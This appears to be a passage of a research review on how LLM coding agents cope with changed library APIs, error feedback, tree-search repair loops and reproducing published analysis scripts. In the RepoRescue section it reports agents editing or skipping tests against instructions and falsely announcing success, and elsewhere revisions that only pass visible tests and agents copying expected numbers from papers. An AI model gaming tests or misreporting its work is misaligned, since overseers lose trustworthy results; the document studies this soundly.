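Modifications were the hardest kind of change, which fits this explanation. If a function keeps its name, every remembered example of it still looks relevant, even those with outdated arguments. In 43.4% of the modifications that models failed to adopt, they used the right function but ignored the change to its parameters. Documentation didn't always help. On modifications, GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 77.7% with only a description to 70.2% with documentation.

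Conflict between remembered usage and the documentation is probably not the whole explanation. New functions have no old usage to remember, yet a third of the programs that used them failed even with documentation. Of the 781 programs that adopted an update but still failed under the best prompt, 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. The models were also small or old (those of known size had at most 34 billion parameters), and the study did not compare changed functions with unchanged ones. LibEvoBench did, and found a gap of six or seven points for strong 2026 models, which suggests that library changes now reduce performance much less than these failure rates imply. But LibEvoBench tested models' memory of libraries, not whether they follow documentation that contradicts that memory.

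### Error messages compared with documentation

*GitChameleon 2.0* can be used to compare the two kinds of help. It contains 328 Python problems from 26 libraries, each tied to a version released between 2014 and 2023. Most of these versions are old enough to be in the models' training data, so the difficulty is choosing the right version rather than learning a new one. The prompt names the version, and the program runs with that version installed. Each problem has a visible test, which can provide feedback, and hidden tests, which decide whether the program is correct.

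*GitChameleon* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the study, describes both conditions. The self-debugging condition applied the Self-Debug method to failed first attempts, using the error trace from the visible test as feedback. In the documentation condition, a search tool selected three documents from a collection of 536 and added them to the prompt.

| Model | Visible test, first attempt | Visible test, after self-debugging | Hidden tests, first attempt | Hidden tests, after self-debugging | Hidden tests, with documentation |
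|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8% | 75.9% | 48.8% | 65.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 76.8% | 48.5% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.0% | 73.8% | 50.0% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Grok 3 | 53.7% | 77.1% | 48.2% | 67.1% | 54.3% |

(The text of the study gives different visible-test rates after self-debugging for Claude, 83%, and GPT-4.1, 69%.)

Self-debugging helped all four models more than documentation did. However, the search tool found only about half of the relevant documents, and documentation would presumably have helped more if it had found them all. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model in the study, solved 55.2% of the tasks on its first attempt, without either kind of help.

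Pass rates on visible tests overstate the benefit of repair. GPT-4.1's first attempts passed the visible and hidden tests at nearly the same rate, but after self-debugging the visible rate was 13 points higher than the hidden one. Some revisions evidently satisfied the visible test without solving the problem. The gap widened for every model Misra and colleagues analyzed.

Their chart of error types resembles Arimbur's results on short problems. It shows that self-debugging reduced AttributeErrors by about 66%, TypeErrors by 59% and failed assertions by 50%, though the paper's text gives 60% to 70% for the last two. Some of the test messages may also be more informative than an ordinary traceback, and a researcher's own script would have no such tests. In a problem about the plotting library seaborn, GPT-4o mini used the deprecated argument `bw`, and the resulting AssertionError contained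 the advice "Use bw_method and bw_adjust instead".

Misra and colleagues also tested agents that could search the web, with and without a sandbox for running code. With search alone, GPT-4o solved 24% to 34% of the problems, compared with 49.1% when it had neither tool. Adding the sandbox raised the success rate in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo, the rate rose from 41.7% to 55.3%. For these older models, running the code helped more reliably than searching the web.

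### Whole repositories

One library change can affect many files in a project. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 193 Python and 122 Java projects that pass their own tests in their original environment but fail them in a modern one. For Python, the modern environment was version 3.13 with current libraries. Changes in outside libraries caused the failure in 113 of the Python projects, and removals from Python's standard library caused most of the others.

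The agents received the failing project without a description of the problem. They could run the tests and read the installed libraries' source code, but the instructions prohibited installing packages or editing the tests. The tool pyupgrade, which applies fixed rewriting rules, repaired 14.5% of the Python projects.

Some agents edited the tests anyway. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each Python repair twice, once as submitted and once after undoing any changes to test files. They also reran two of the systems with test edits blocked.

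| System | As submitted | Test edits undone | Test edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 51.8% | 49.7% | not run |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, also in Claude Code, showed the same kind of drop. About 90% of the edits were plausible adaptations, such as moving the tests from an abandoned testing library to a current one. The other 10% bypassed the tests, for instance by skipping them. Kimi's result with the block in place shows that an agent able to repair the source code may still change the tests if it is allowed to.

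On the Java projects, where the compiler checks every call before the program runs, GPT-5.2 repaired 86.5% of compilation failures and 65.7% of run-time failures. Its overall rate was 74.6%, or 71.3% after undoing test edits. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with the Python ones because they had already updated the Java projects' build settings.

Difficulty depended on how many parts of the project had to change together. In a subset of 116 Python projects, every system completed most repairs confined to one file. GPT-5.2 repaired all 14 projects that needed coordinated changes across the whole codebase, while no system in Claude Code repaired more than two. This gap may be exaggerated because Lin and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels from successful repairs, and only GPT-5.2 had succeeded on many of these projects.

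Agents also stopped too early. Of the 67 Python projects that no system repaired, 25 had at least one attempt that passed 95% or more of the tests, and in 7 of those projects an attempt failed only one test. Lin and colleagues estimate that 32% to 76% of failed sessions, depending on the system, ended with the agent announcing success while visible tests were still failing.

Some repaired libraries passed their old tests but still failed in realistic use. Of 34 abandoned Python projects whose tests passed after repair, 22 worked in realistic use, and only 12 of those had a relevant repair and no new defect. One project, PyCG, maps which functions in a program call which others. It first crashed on import because a module it needed was gone. After an agent or a person fixed that, a second fault appeared, but only when another tool called PyCG in a way that its 29 unit tests didn't cover. The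 new defects in other projects included blanket exception handlers.

Results with a newer model are similar. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, gave agents an hour to upgrade a library in a real project and adapt the code. GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, the best of ten combinations of model and harness, solved 100 of 203 tasks (49.3%). Only ten tasks were in Python, and it solved six of them. More capable models have since come out.

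The GPT-5.5 agents read the installed library's code in 151 to 178 of the 203 runs, depending on the harness, but consulted documentation or release notes in only 18 to 97. Consulting them more often did not by itself lead to more solved tasks. The agent in Copilot CLI consulted them in 18 runs, and the agent in Codex, which did so in 97, solved 99 tasks. The most common failure was an incomplete migration, in which the agent updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. Instructions to read the migration guide, update every affected file and test the result helped Copilot CLI solve 15 more tasks and Codex 6 more.

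### What a more useful message would contain

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, varied only the content of the error message. They tested models on text adventure games, not code. A model had four tries to write a winning plan of at most four commands, such as "go east" and "take spork". After each failure, their harness, VeriHarness, returned one of four kinds of feedback. The table shows how many of 50 games each model won.

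| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A plain message that the command was not allowed | 14 | 8 |
| The position of the failed command and the command itself | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus a list of allowed commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus a list of allowed commands, as labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

Most of the gain came from the list of allowed commands, and the format hardly mattered. An ordinary traceback resembles the second row, since it gives the failing line and the name that failed but no alternatives. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 HumanEval problems, but Qwen passed the visible test on every first attempt, so the test gave no evidence about repairing code.

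The result applies most directly to errors caused by wrong arguments. A function accepts a limited number of arguments, and a harness can read the list from the installed library and add it to the traceback. Missing functions are harder to handle this way, because NumPy's main module has hundreds of names, most of them irrelevant to any given error, whereas the game listed at most 12 commands. The harness would need to supply the specific replacement, which it could take from the release notes or, as with `numpy.trapz`, from the deprecation warning in an earlier version.

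An error message can name a replacement without explaining how to use it. The seaborn message gave two replacements for `bw` but did not explain the difference. The problem asked for a bandwidth scaled by 1.5, which `bw_adjust` does, while `bw_method` sets the rule for choosing the initial bandwidth. A line of documentation for each argument would make this clear. The message should also include the installed version number, mainly so that the harness or the agent can find the documentation for the right version. LibEvoBench suggests that the number alone would not help the model.

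None of this helps when a function keeps its name and arguments but returns something different. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the JavaScript library lodash. In an old version, `_.sample()` with a count of 3 returned three random items, but a newer version ignores the count and returns one. A chat program that used the function failed six tests after the upgrade, and the errors pointed to the test file, not to lodash.

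BBCFixer runs the failing test under both the old and new versions of the library and records each call into it. It then compares the results, picks the differing call most likely to have caused the failure, and gives the agent that call and the related changes in the library's source code. This selection is needed because the full set of changes between two versions had a median length of 115,866 lines. On 100 such failures in Python and JavaScript, with two inexpensive models, agents given this evidence had an average pass rate up to 17% higher than agents without it and took up to 27% fewer steps per successful repair. The method needs an old environment that still works and a test that fails, and many research scripts have neither.

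## One outdated LightGBM argument, repeated until the budget ran out

In a simple repair loop, every revision follows the latest error message. Many agents for machine learning research instead keep dozens of versions of a program and choose which one to revise next, so the model may never see one version's error message when it works on another. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this in two such agents, AIDE and ML-Master. In its clearest example, the machine learning library LightGBM had stopped accepting an argument, and AIDE kept passing it until 72 of its 74 programs had failed.

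### How AIDE and ML-Master search

AIDE writes Python programs that train a model on a dataset and make predictions. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe its attempts as a tree, in which each node is a complete program and its children are revisions of it. Each program also reports a validation score, which measures its predictions on data kept out of training. The search rule, which *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) also describes, has four steps:

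1. The language model writes several independent drafts, and each one starts its own branch.
2. AIDE decides at random whether to debug or improve. To debug, it picks a random failed program that has no revision yet, as long as the chain of repairs leading to it is not too long.
3. To improve, it takes the working program with the best validation score. If no program works yet, it requests a new draft.
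4. AIDE runs the new program and a language model reviews the output. The program counts as failed if it stopped on an error, if the reviewer found a bug, or if there is no validation score. AIDE then returns to step 2.

The model's prompt is different at each kind of step:

| Step | Main contents of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Draft | The task, and summaries of the programs that worked |
| Improve | The task, the best program, and the same summaries |
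| Debug | The task, the failed program, and that program's output |

Only the debugging prompt contains an error message, and only the one from the program under repair. In AIDE's code, the summaries cover only programs that worked, although Jiang and colleagues say they include debugging hints, such as mismatched array shapes. If nothing has worked yet, the summary is empty and a new draft can repeat any earlier mistake.

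ML-Master, by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, uses the same three actions but a different rule for choosing where to work. Starting from the root, it repeatedly moves to the child $v$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(v) = \frac{Q_v}{N_v} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_v}}$$

where $Q_v$ is the total reward earned in that branch, $N_v$ the number of visits to it, and $C$ a constant. The left-hand term favors branches that have done well, and the right-hand term favors branches with few visits. A failed program earns −1. A working program earns a point for a new best score, a point for removing its parent's fault, and a point for completing a series of improvements.

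ML-Master also has a memory that covers the program's parent and the programs at the same depth in parallel branches. Liu and colleagues say this memory includes error diagnostics, but in the logs that Au and colleagues examined, it recorded that a program was buggy but not why. One run made the same kind of call up to 12 times in a row, each time hitting the same incompatibility between scikit-learn and XGBoost.

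### The rainfall task

Au and colleagues ran both agents on nine prediction tasks with tabular data, most of them from Kaggle competitions. Both used GPT-5-mini in every run. Each run was limited to two hours on 22 processor cores. Each agent made ten runs per task with different random seeds, for 90 runs in each condition.

In task S5E3, the program uses weather measurements to predict whether it will rain. The score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random rainy day above a random dry one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

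LightGBM builds its predictions from a long series of small decision trees, and too many trees can make the predictions worse. Early stopping ends training once the validation score has stopped improving for a set number of trees. Programmers used to request it by passing `early_stopping_rounds` to the training function. LightGBM's *Releases* lists several such arguments as deprecated in version 3.3.0, from 2021. Version 4.0.0, from 2023, stopped accepting this one, and yuta100101 reported in *cross_validate don't work with LightGBM v4.0.0* that the change had broken another project's tests.

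Between those versions, the old argument triggered a warning with the advice "Pass 'early_stopping()' callback via 'callbacks' argument instead", which appears in LightGBM's *deprecate advanced args of train() and cv() functions*. (A callback is a function that the library calls after each tree.) Since the removal, the call has raised `TypeError: train() got an unexpected keyword argument 'early_stopping_rounds'`, quoted in katieminjoo's *Applying early_stopping in LightGBM*. The advice disappeared when the old code stopped working, as it did with `numpy.trapz`.

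In run 6 of the rainfall task, AIDE's first draft used the old argument. LightGBM raised the TypeError, but the draft had a try/except block that caught it silently. This invented fragment shows how such a block works:

```python
try:
    model = lgb.train(params, train_set, valid_sets=[valid_set],
                      early_stopping_rounds=50)
except Exception:
    model = None
```

After the handler catches the TypeError, the program continues without a model. If it ends without a score, AIDE marks it as failed, but the next debugging prompt doesn't include the TypeError. If a later line tries to use the missing model, Python raises an error about `None`, and the traceback points to that line instead of the outdated argument.

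AIDE wrote nearly identical code 72 more times. Only 2 of the 74 programs worked. The better one, which scored 0.8748, trained a single LightGBM model with a fixed 1,000 trees, and its code included the remark "no early stopping due to environment limitations". The LLM must have received some information about the error on that branch, but it deleted the argument instead of finding the replacement.

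That program was the 21st of the run, and at most one of the 53 later programs worked, even though AIDE now had a working program to improve. The improvement prompt contained that program but not the error, so the model may have kept putting early stopping back in as an obvious improvement.

With the remedy in place, the same run produced 39 programs, of which 31 worked. It produced fewer programs because working programs take longer, since they train their models to the end instead of crashing early. The final program combined one XGBoost model with two LightGBM models and scored 0.9515. It used the new callback for LightGBM but still passed `early_stopping_rounds` to XGBoost, where the argument remains valid, so banning the argument by name alone would have broken a correct call.

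### The shared registry

The remedy, which Au and colleagues call a debug consultant, carries information about errors from one branch to all the others:

1. **Compress the error.** When a program crashes, the consultant reduces the traceback to the error type, a short signature and the approach that caused it.
2. **Store it.** The compressed record goes into a registry for the whole tree. If another program later gets past the same error, the registry adds the approach that worked.
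3. **Inject it.** Every prompt for a draft or an improvement includes the list of banned patterns and proven fixes. A debugging prompt includes the records that match the current error, with failed approaches marked "never do this".
4. **Halt dead ends.** If a program times out or leaves an empty log, the agent abandons that branch.

A registry entry looks like this:

```
BANNED: lgb.train(..., verbose_eval=N) → TypeError
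USE: callbacks=[lgb.log_evaluation(period=N)]
```

The `verbose_eval` argument set how often LightGBM printed its progress, and LightGBM also replaced it with a callback. The entry gives the replacement, which the TypeError does not include. The consultant takes it from a program that worked, not from the documentation, so one branch still has to find the fix before the others can use it.

The registry can only store errors that reach the log. In the assisted rainfall run, the TypeError reached the log, and the registry stored it at the first step. If a handler had hidden the error there too, the registry would have had no error type to record, and the rule about empty logs would have ended the branch only if the program had printed nothing.

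Other 2026 systems for automated research share records of failed attempts in similar ways. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), one agent classifies each failed attempt using a fixed set of failure types, and another reads all the records before proposing the next experiment.

### Results

The table compares AIDE with and without the registry over all nine tasks.

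| Measure | AIDE alone | With the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that repeated a bug already seen in the same run | 46.0% | 7.8% |
| First-attempt fix rate | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average attempts needed to recover | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Programs that worked | 54.7% (2,464 of 4,507) | 79.0% (2,889 of 3,655) |
| Runs with no valid result | 17 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Gold medals | 22 | 38 |

A run earns a gold medal if its score would place it in the top 10% of the human competitors. The first-attempt fix rate is defined a little more loosely here than in the studies of short problems. Au and colleagues looked for streaks of consecutive failed programs in AIDE's log and counted how often the next attempt worked. Because AIDE jumps between branches, the next attempt may not be a revision of the program that failed.

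All 90 of ML-Master's runs gave a valid result even without the registry, but its gold medals still rose from 18 to 29 with it.

The gains were very uneven across tasks. Scores in this table are averages over the runs that gave a valid result.

| Task | Working programs, AIDE alone | Working programs, with registry | Score, AIDE alone | Score, with registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis (lower is better) | 57.5% | 85.6% | 0.394 | 0.384 |
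| GNSS | 64.4% | 81.5% | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Spaceship | 86.2% | 72.5% | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| Wine | 54.2% | 82.1% | 0.375 | 0.407 |
| S5E3 (rainfall) | 64.1% | 85.1% | 0.888 | 0.954 |
| S5E6 | 8.8% | 56.1% | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| S5E7 | 89.8% | 87.3% | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| S5E8 | 8.6% | 59.2% | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| S5E12 | 13.7% | 64.4% | 0.727 | 0.725 |

AIDE alone had a higher share of working programs on Spaceship and, by a small margin, on S5E7. Where most programs already work, the registry has few failures to prevent. Its better average on Spaceship comes from one very poor run by AIDE alone (0.618). AIDE alone scored higher on six of the nine seeds where both versions gave a result.

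On S5E8 and S5E12, the share of working programs rose by about 50 percentage points, but the average score fell slightly. The benefit was that all ten runs on each task produced a result, up from six and seven. Across all tasks, the correlation between a run's number of working programs and its score was 0.22, so that number explains only about 5% of the variation in scores.

The extra gold medals are also concentrated in single tasks. Of AIDE's 16, 10 apparently came from the rainfall task, since AIDE alone won no medals there and the assisted version won one in every run. Of ML-Master's 11, 10 came from the GNSS task.

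### Was it the registry?

Au and colleagues attribute the rainfall result to AIDE having 31 working programs instead of 2, which gave it the chance to discover better methods. But the number of working programs probably does not explain why the other rainfall runs scored lower without assistance. Leaving out run 6 and one run that failed completely, the eight remaining runs of AIDE alone had about 46 working programs each, nearly the same as the assisted runs (47). They scored between 0.877 and 0.902, while the assisted runs scored between 0.910 and 0.963.

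The timing of the gains also suggests this. The registry starts to help after a program in the run has crashed, so it should not affect the first program. But the first program worked in 69% of assisted runs, compared with 3% of runs by AIDE alone. Au and colleagues attribute this to the consultant supplying the constraints before the agent writes any code. That would require the registry to hold entries from earlier runs, or the assisted prompts to contain other useful information. If entries did carry over, the result is still useful to someone who runs many jobs on one machine, but it doesn't measure how fast an agent learns within one run.

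The four programs that Au and colleagues published in full suggest further differences between the assisted and unassisted runs. Only the two assisted programs print their scores in a special machine-readable line. AIDE counts a program without a readable score as failed, so a fixed format could by itself raise the share of programs counted as working. On the wine task, the unassisted program reads a column named `Id` and the assisted one reads a column named `id`. Each program would raise a KeyError if its column were missing, so the two runs apparently used different copies of the data.

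A separate experiment by Au and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They told AIDE to spend more effort on tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model. The instructions didn't mention outdated arguments, yet they seem to have eliminated failed runs on several tasks. On S5E8, four of AIDE's ten ordinary runs had failed and the rest averaged 0.969. If failed runs count as zero, getting a result from all ten would raise the average by 0.388, and the reported gains were 0.384 to 0.388. The same arithmetic reproduces the gains on S5E6, S5E7 and S5E12. Either the failures were easy to prevent in several ways, or the modified versions of AIDE shared some other improvement.

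The baseline may also have been more likely to repeat itself than AIDE usually is, because Au and colleagues let it make up to 20 consecutive repairs on one branch. *ConflictGuide* (2026), another study that uses AIDE's search, kept a limit of 3.

Au and colleagues did not compare the registry with an equally long text that carries no useful information, which would have been a stricter test. *MetaShare* (2026) included such a control for agents that share failures while searching for better agent designs. It shuffled the failure records so that they no longer matched the approaches that had failed, but kept their length. The comparison indicated that the gain came from the match between each approach and its outcome, not from the additional text.

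The fall in repeated bugs, from 46.0% to 7.8%, is the result least affected by these doubts, because a list of banned calls should have that effect. It is less clear how much of the improvement in scores came from the registry. The study also used one small model, since more than a thousand two-hour runs on a frontier model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. A stronger model might write fewer outdated calls or find the replacement after a single error. All nine tasks were tabular and relied mostly on a few libraries, which suits a short list of banned calls. A simulation code with unusual dependencies would probably produce more varied errors and fewer chances to reuse a fix.

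### Backtracking after similar errors

Au and colleagues also tried giving up on failing branches sooner. If the same error recurs three times along a path, the agent returns to where the error first appeared and chooses among the neighboring programs using Thompson sampling, a method for dividing tries among uncertain options.

Each candidate $i$ has a probability distribution over its quality, $\text{Beta}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$, which starts at $\text{Beta}(1, 1)$, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The agent draws a random number from each distribution and expands the candidate with the highest draw. It then runs the new program and computes a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0 for a failure, and updates the distribution:

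$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i + r, \qquad \beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + (1 - r)$$

After three failures, a candidate has the distribution $\text{Beta}(1, 4)$, with a mean of 0.2. An untried candidate gets a higher draw 80% of the time, so the agent usually moves on but sometimes returns to the failing branch.

Au and colleagues report that Thompson sampling cut the number of runs with no valid result from 33 to 15 out of 90. Both versions of AIDE in this comparison began with 20 drafts. Ordinary AIDE, with its usual 5 drafts, had only 17 failed runs, so the extra drafts had nearly doubled the failures, and Thompson sampling brought them back to about the original number.

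The comparison doesn't test backtracking either. To isolate the effect of the sampling, Au and colleagues set AIDE's own limit on consecutive repairs equal to the threshold for similar errors, so the backtracking rule had no effect. Scores were better with sampling on three tasks, worse on five and tied on one. In MLEvolve, another machine learning agent, the same change improved scores on five tasks and worsened them on three.

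Backtracking has a more basic weakness when the error comes from an outdated argument. The agent leaves the failing branch without passing information about the error to other branches, so the next draft can contain the same call.

### Would a single history avoid the problem?

Many coding agents work through a single sequence of attempts and keep every command and error in the model's context. Jiang and colleagues avoided this design in AIDE because the growing history eventually fills the context, and chose short prompts built around one program at a time. The problem that Au and colleagues call context isolation is a side effect of that choice.

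An agent with a single history would not have this problem in the same form, because the first TypeError message would be in every later prompt until the harness trimmed or summarized it. An agent in a harness such as Codex can also open the installed library's source code, as most of the GPT-5.5 agents did in Luo and colleagues' upgrade tasks, and see which arguments the function accepts.

The available comparison is old and indirect. In the 2024 results on MLE-bench, OpenAI's set of 75 Kaggle competitions, AIDE with GPT-4o made a valid submission in 54.9% of cases. With the same model, two agents that followed a single line of attempts, OpenHands and MLAB, did so in 52.0% and 44.3% of cases. A complete history evidently did not make those agents more reliable, though the figures don't show how many of their failures were repeats.

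A model may also ignore information in its context. Au and colleagues inserted a misleading data analysis into AIDE's prompts. AIDE acknowledged the analysis in only 21% of cases, and it affected the choice of input variables in about 5%. Ignoring it was often sensible, because it described columns such as `p_days` that were missing from the rainfall data, for example. A banned call paired with its replacement is much easier to act on, which may be one reason the registry worked.

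An agent that works in a single history can also lose its record of failures. An O'Reilly article describes a popular research loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits one training script and runs a five-minute experiment. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it restores the previous version. Karpathy's run found 20 improvements in 700 experiments over 48 hours. Restoring the old version removes a faulty call from the script along with any sign that it failed, so the agent has to keep a record of the failure in its context or in separate notes.

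Running several agents in parallel brings the isolation back, even if each one keeps its full history, because an error that one agent has solved is still new to the others. *Gödel Forest* (2026) addresses this by having parallel workers write summaries of their failures to a shared memory while keeping their search trees private.

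## Published analysis scripts that no longer run

The agents in the rainfall task wrote new programs, and nobody could tell them in advance what result to expect. When a researcher downloads the code behind a published paper, the result is already in print and the script has worked at least once. Often it no longer does. Ana Trisovic and colleagues found in 2022 that about 74% of the R scripts in shared replication datasets failed in a clean environment. (R is a programming language for statistics.)

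Published analysis scripts that no longer run seem well suited to the repair loop, because many of their faults are missing packages and wrong file paths, which produce error messages, and the original output can serve as a reference result. But a revision can also get a script running by changing the data it reads or the analysis it performs.

### Five R studies, broken on purpose

Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) tested this kind of repair in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*. They found five papers whose R code and data still gave the published results in a container, which is an isolated software environment. They then copied the scripts and added the kinds of faults that earlier surveys had found to be most common, producing 130 test cases with one or more faults each.

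| Category | What is wrong | Examples | What the error message usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The script cannot run, but the analysis is intact | A wrong file path, a missing package, a typo | The correct path or name |
| B | The code needs small repairs, and it also has at least one category A fault | An outdated package, a missing variable, a few missing lines | The line that should have created the variable |
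| C | Part of the analysis is missing, often alongside faults from A and B | A function without a body, an incomplete block of code | What the missing part should compute |

In one category C case, the original script had a function called `linterp`, which fits a straight line to data and uses its slope to calculate new values. Shah and colleagues replaced the function's body with a single command that stops the program with the message "Not implemented". A model can locate the gap from this message, but it has to work out the missing calculation from the paper or the other scripts. The broken version also listed an argument, `x.out`, that the original function did not have, so the function's first line was misleading too.

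Shah and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model. In the prompt-based workflow, the harness sent the failing script and its log to the model, ran the script that came back, and repeated this up to five times. They tried three levels of context:

- The minimal prompt had the script, the log and a request to fix the problem.
- The medium prompt added the text of the paper.
- The full prompt added the study's other scripts and more detailed instructions.

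Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-480B) each attempted every case at every level, for a total of 1,170 runs.

In the agent-based workflow, the coding agents OpenCode and Claude Code worked inside the container. They could list folders, open and edit files, and run the script any number of times within 20 minutes. Both used Qwen3-Coder as their model, so comparing them with the prompted Qwen3-Coder holds the model fixed.

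A repair counted as a success only if the script ran to the end and reproduced the original output. This rule is much stricter than PyFixer's, which accepts any clean exit.

| Workflow, all with Qwen3-Coder | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, up to five rounds | 52.9% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| OpenCode, up to 20 minutes | 81.5% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Claude Code, up to 20 minutes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 82.1% |

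Extra context helped most in category C. GPT-4o repaired 42.9% of these cases with the minimal prompt and 71.4% with the full one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 59.2% to 73.5%. This makes sense because the paper and the other scripts contain clues about a missing calculation that the log lacks. On simpler faults the extra text was less useful, and Gemini's results fell slightly when the paper's text was added to the prompt. Qwen3-Coder repaired 52.9% of category A cases at every level of context.

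### Did the workflow make the difference?

Shah and colleagues attribute the agents' advantage to their access to the environment and their freedom to iterate. The results across categories support the role of access. The error message for a wrong file path contains the path that failed but not the files that exist. An agent can list the folder and find the right file, while a prompted model has to guess, because the paper and the other scripts may not contain the answer. This would explain why extra context did nothing for Qwen3-Coder in category A, and why the agents' gains were largest there. Claude Code gained 43 percentage points over prompting in category A and 28 in category C. The paper's conclusion describes the gains as particularly strong for complex failures, but its figures show the opposite.

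However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of budget. R normally stops at the first error, so it reports the faults in a script one at a time. A prompted model that fixes only the reported fault runs out of rounds after five, while an agent with 20 minutes may run a fast script many more times. Giving the prompted model 20 minutes, or the agents five runs, would have shown how much of the gap came from the extra attempts.

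Repair rates also depended on the harness and model. With the same model and time limit, Claude Code beat OpenCode by 13 to 15 points in every category. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with only the script and the log, repaired 78.7% of category B cases, slightly more than OpenCode did with Qwen3-Coder.

A more awkward problem is that the reference outputs were inside the agents' container. The instructions gave the folder's location and told the agents not to open it until the repaired script had run, then to compare the outputs themselves and record a verdict. Shah and colleagues watched the live logs and report that no agent opened the folder before finishing its repair. Still, the prompted models had no such folder, and an agent that found a mismatch with time left would have had a reason to revise its work. Keeping the reference outputs outside the container until the end would have removed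 this doubt.

The agents' scores probably cover fewer cases than the prompted results, although the paper describes both workflows as using the same set. Most of the prompted results fit 34 cases in category A, 47 in B and 49 in C, or 130 in total. The exceptions, such as Qwen3-Coder's 54.2% in category C (26 out of 48), would fit if one or two cases were missing. But Claude Code's 96.3% in category A, for example, is 26 out of 27, and no whole number out of 34 gives that rate. If the agents' missing runs were failures, Claude Code's rate in category A would drop to 76%, which is still far above 53%, but OpenCode's advantage in category C could disappear.

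All 130 cases come from five papers, so the results depend heavily on how well each agent handled those five. Shah and colleagues also created the faults themselves, by damaging scripts that had worked in the same container, so a complete repair always existed. A script that has aged naturally may depend on a package that nobody can install any more or that now calculates something differently.

### Faults that came with the files

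For *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) collected the code and data of 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They removed identifying details but left the code unchanged, including its original faults. Many of the packages lacked a full list of the software they needed, or contained file paths that existed only on the author's computer. The agents had to reproduce 221 specific results, and could install software but not search the web. Each agent attempted the full set three times.

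| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks where the agent could not get a result | 0% | 17.8% |

Claude Code got every paper's code to run, so all of its wrong answers (6.6% of tasks) came from runs that finished. Codex often got stuck on missing R packages and hard-coded file paths, and about a quarter of its answers were wrong on the tasks it did complete.

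This is encouraging evidence that the GESIS results extend to real faults, but it has two limits. The two systems differed in model, harness and prompt, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the gap between them. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues also kept only results that came out identically when they ran the code three times by hand, so the benchmark does not cover code that people could not get working.

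Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced from the files. Claude Code and Codex both recognized this every time. When Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published paper in the folder, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting the problem. The paper helped on the other tasks. Codex in particular got stuck less often, probably because the paper explained which files to run and in what order.

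A paper can therefore supply both the context for a repair and the answer the repair should produce. In the GESIS experiment, the agents and the models with medium or full prompts all had the paper. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, lists a similar failure, where an agent repeats a number that came with the released code.

### Rebuilding missing functions

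Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, avoided this problem by deleting every numerical result from the papers they gave to agents. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, extends the idea behind category C to machine learning research. They took the public code of four papers, selected 85 functions that the experiments needed, and replaced the body of one or more with a statement that raises a `NotImplementedError`. The agent had to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. A task counted as solved if every reported number was within 5% of the original code's result. Each task had a budget of 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1.

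| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

With five functions missing, most models solved almost nothing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would presumably do much better, but scores dropped steeply when just one more function was missing. Models can often infer a single missing function from the surrounding code. GPT-4o solved 34.1% of the tasks with one missing function without seeing the paper, nearly as many as with it. The paper mattered more as more functions went missing, and with four missing, the agent without it solved none. GPT-4o and Gemini showed a similar dependence on context in category C.

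Kim and colleagues also found that the agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs the agent recovered from a crash and produced a program that ran to the end, and in 18.6% it ended with correct code. If both figures refer to the same recoveries, about a third of the repaired programs gave a wrong result.

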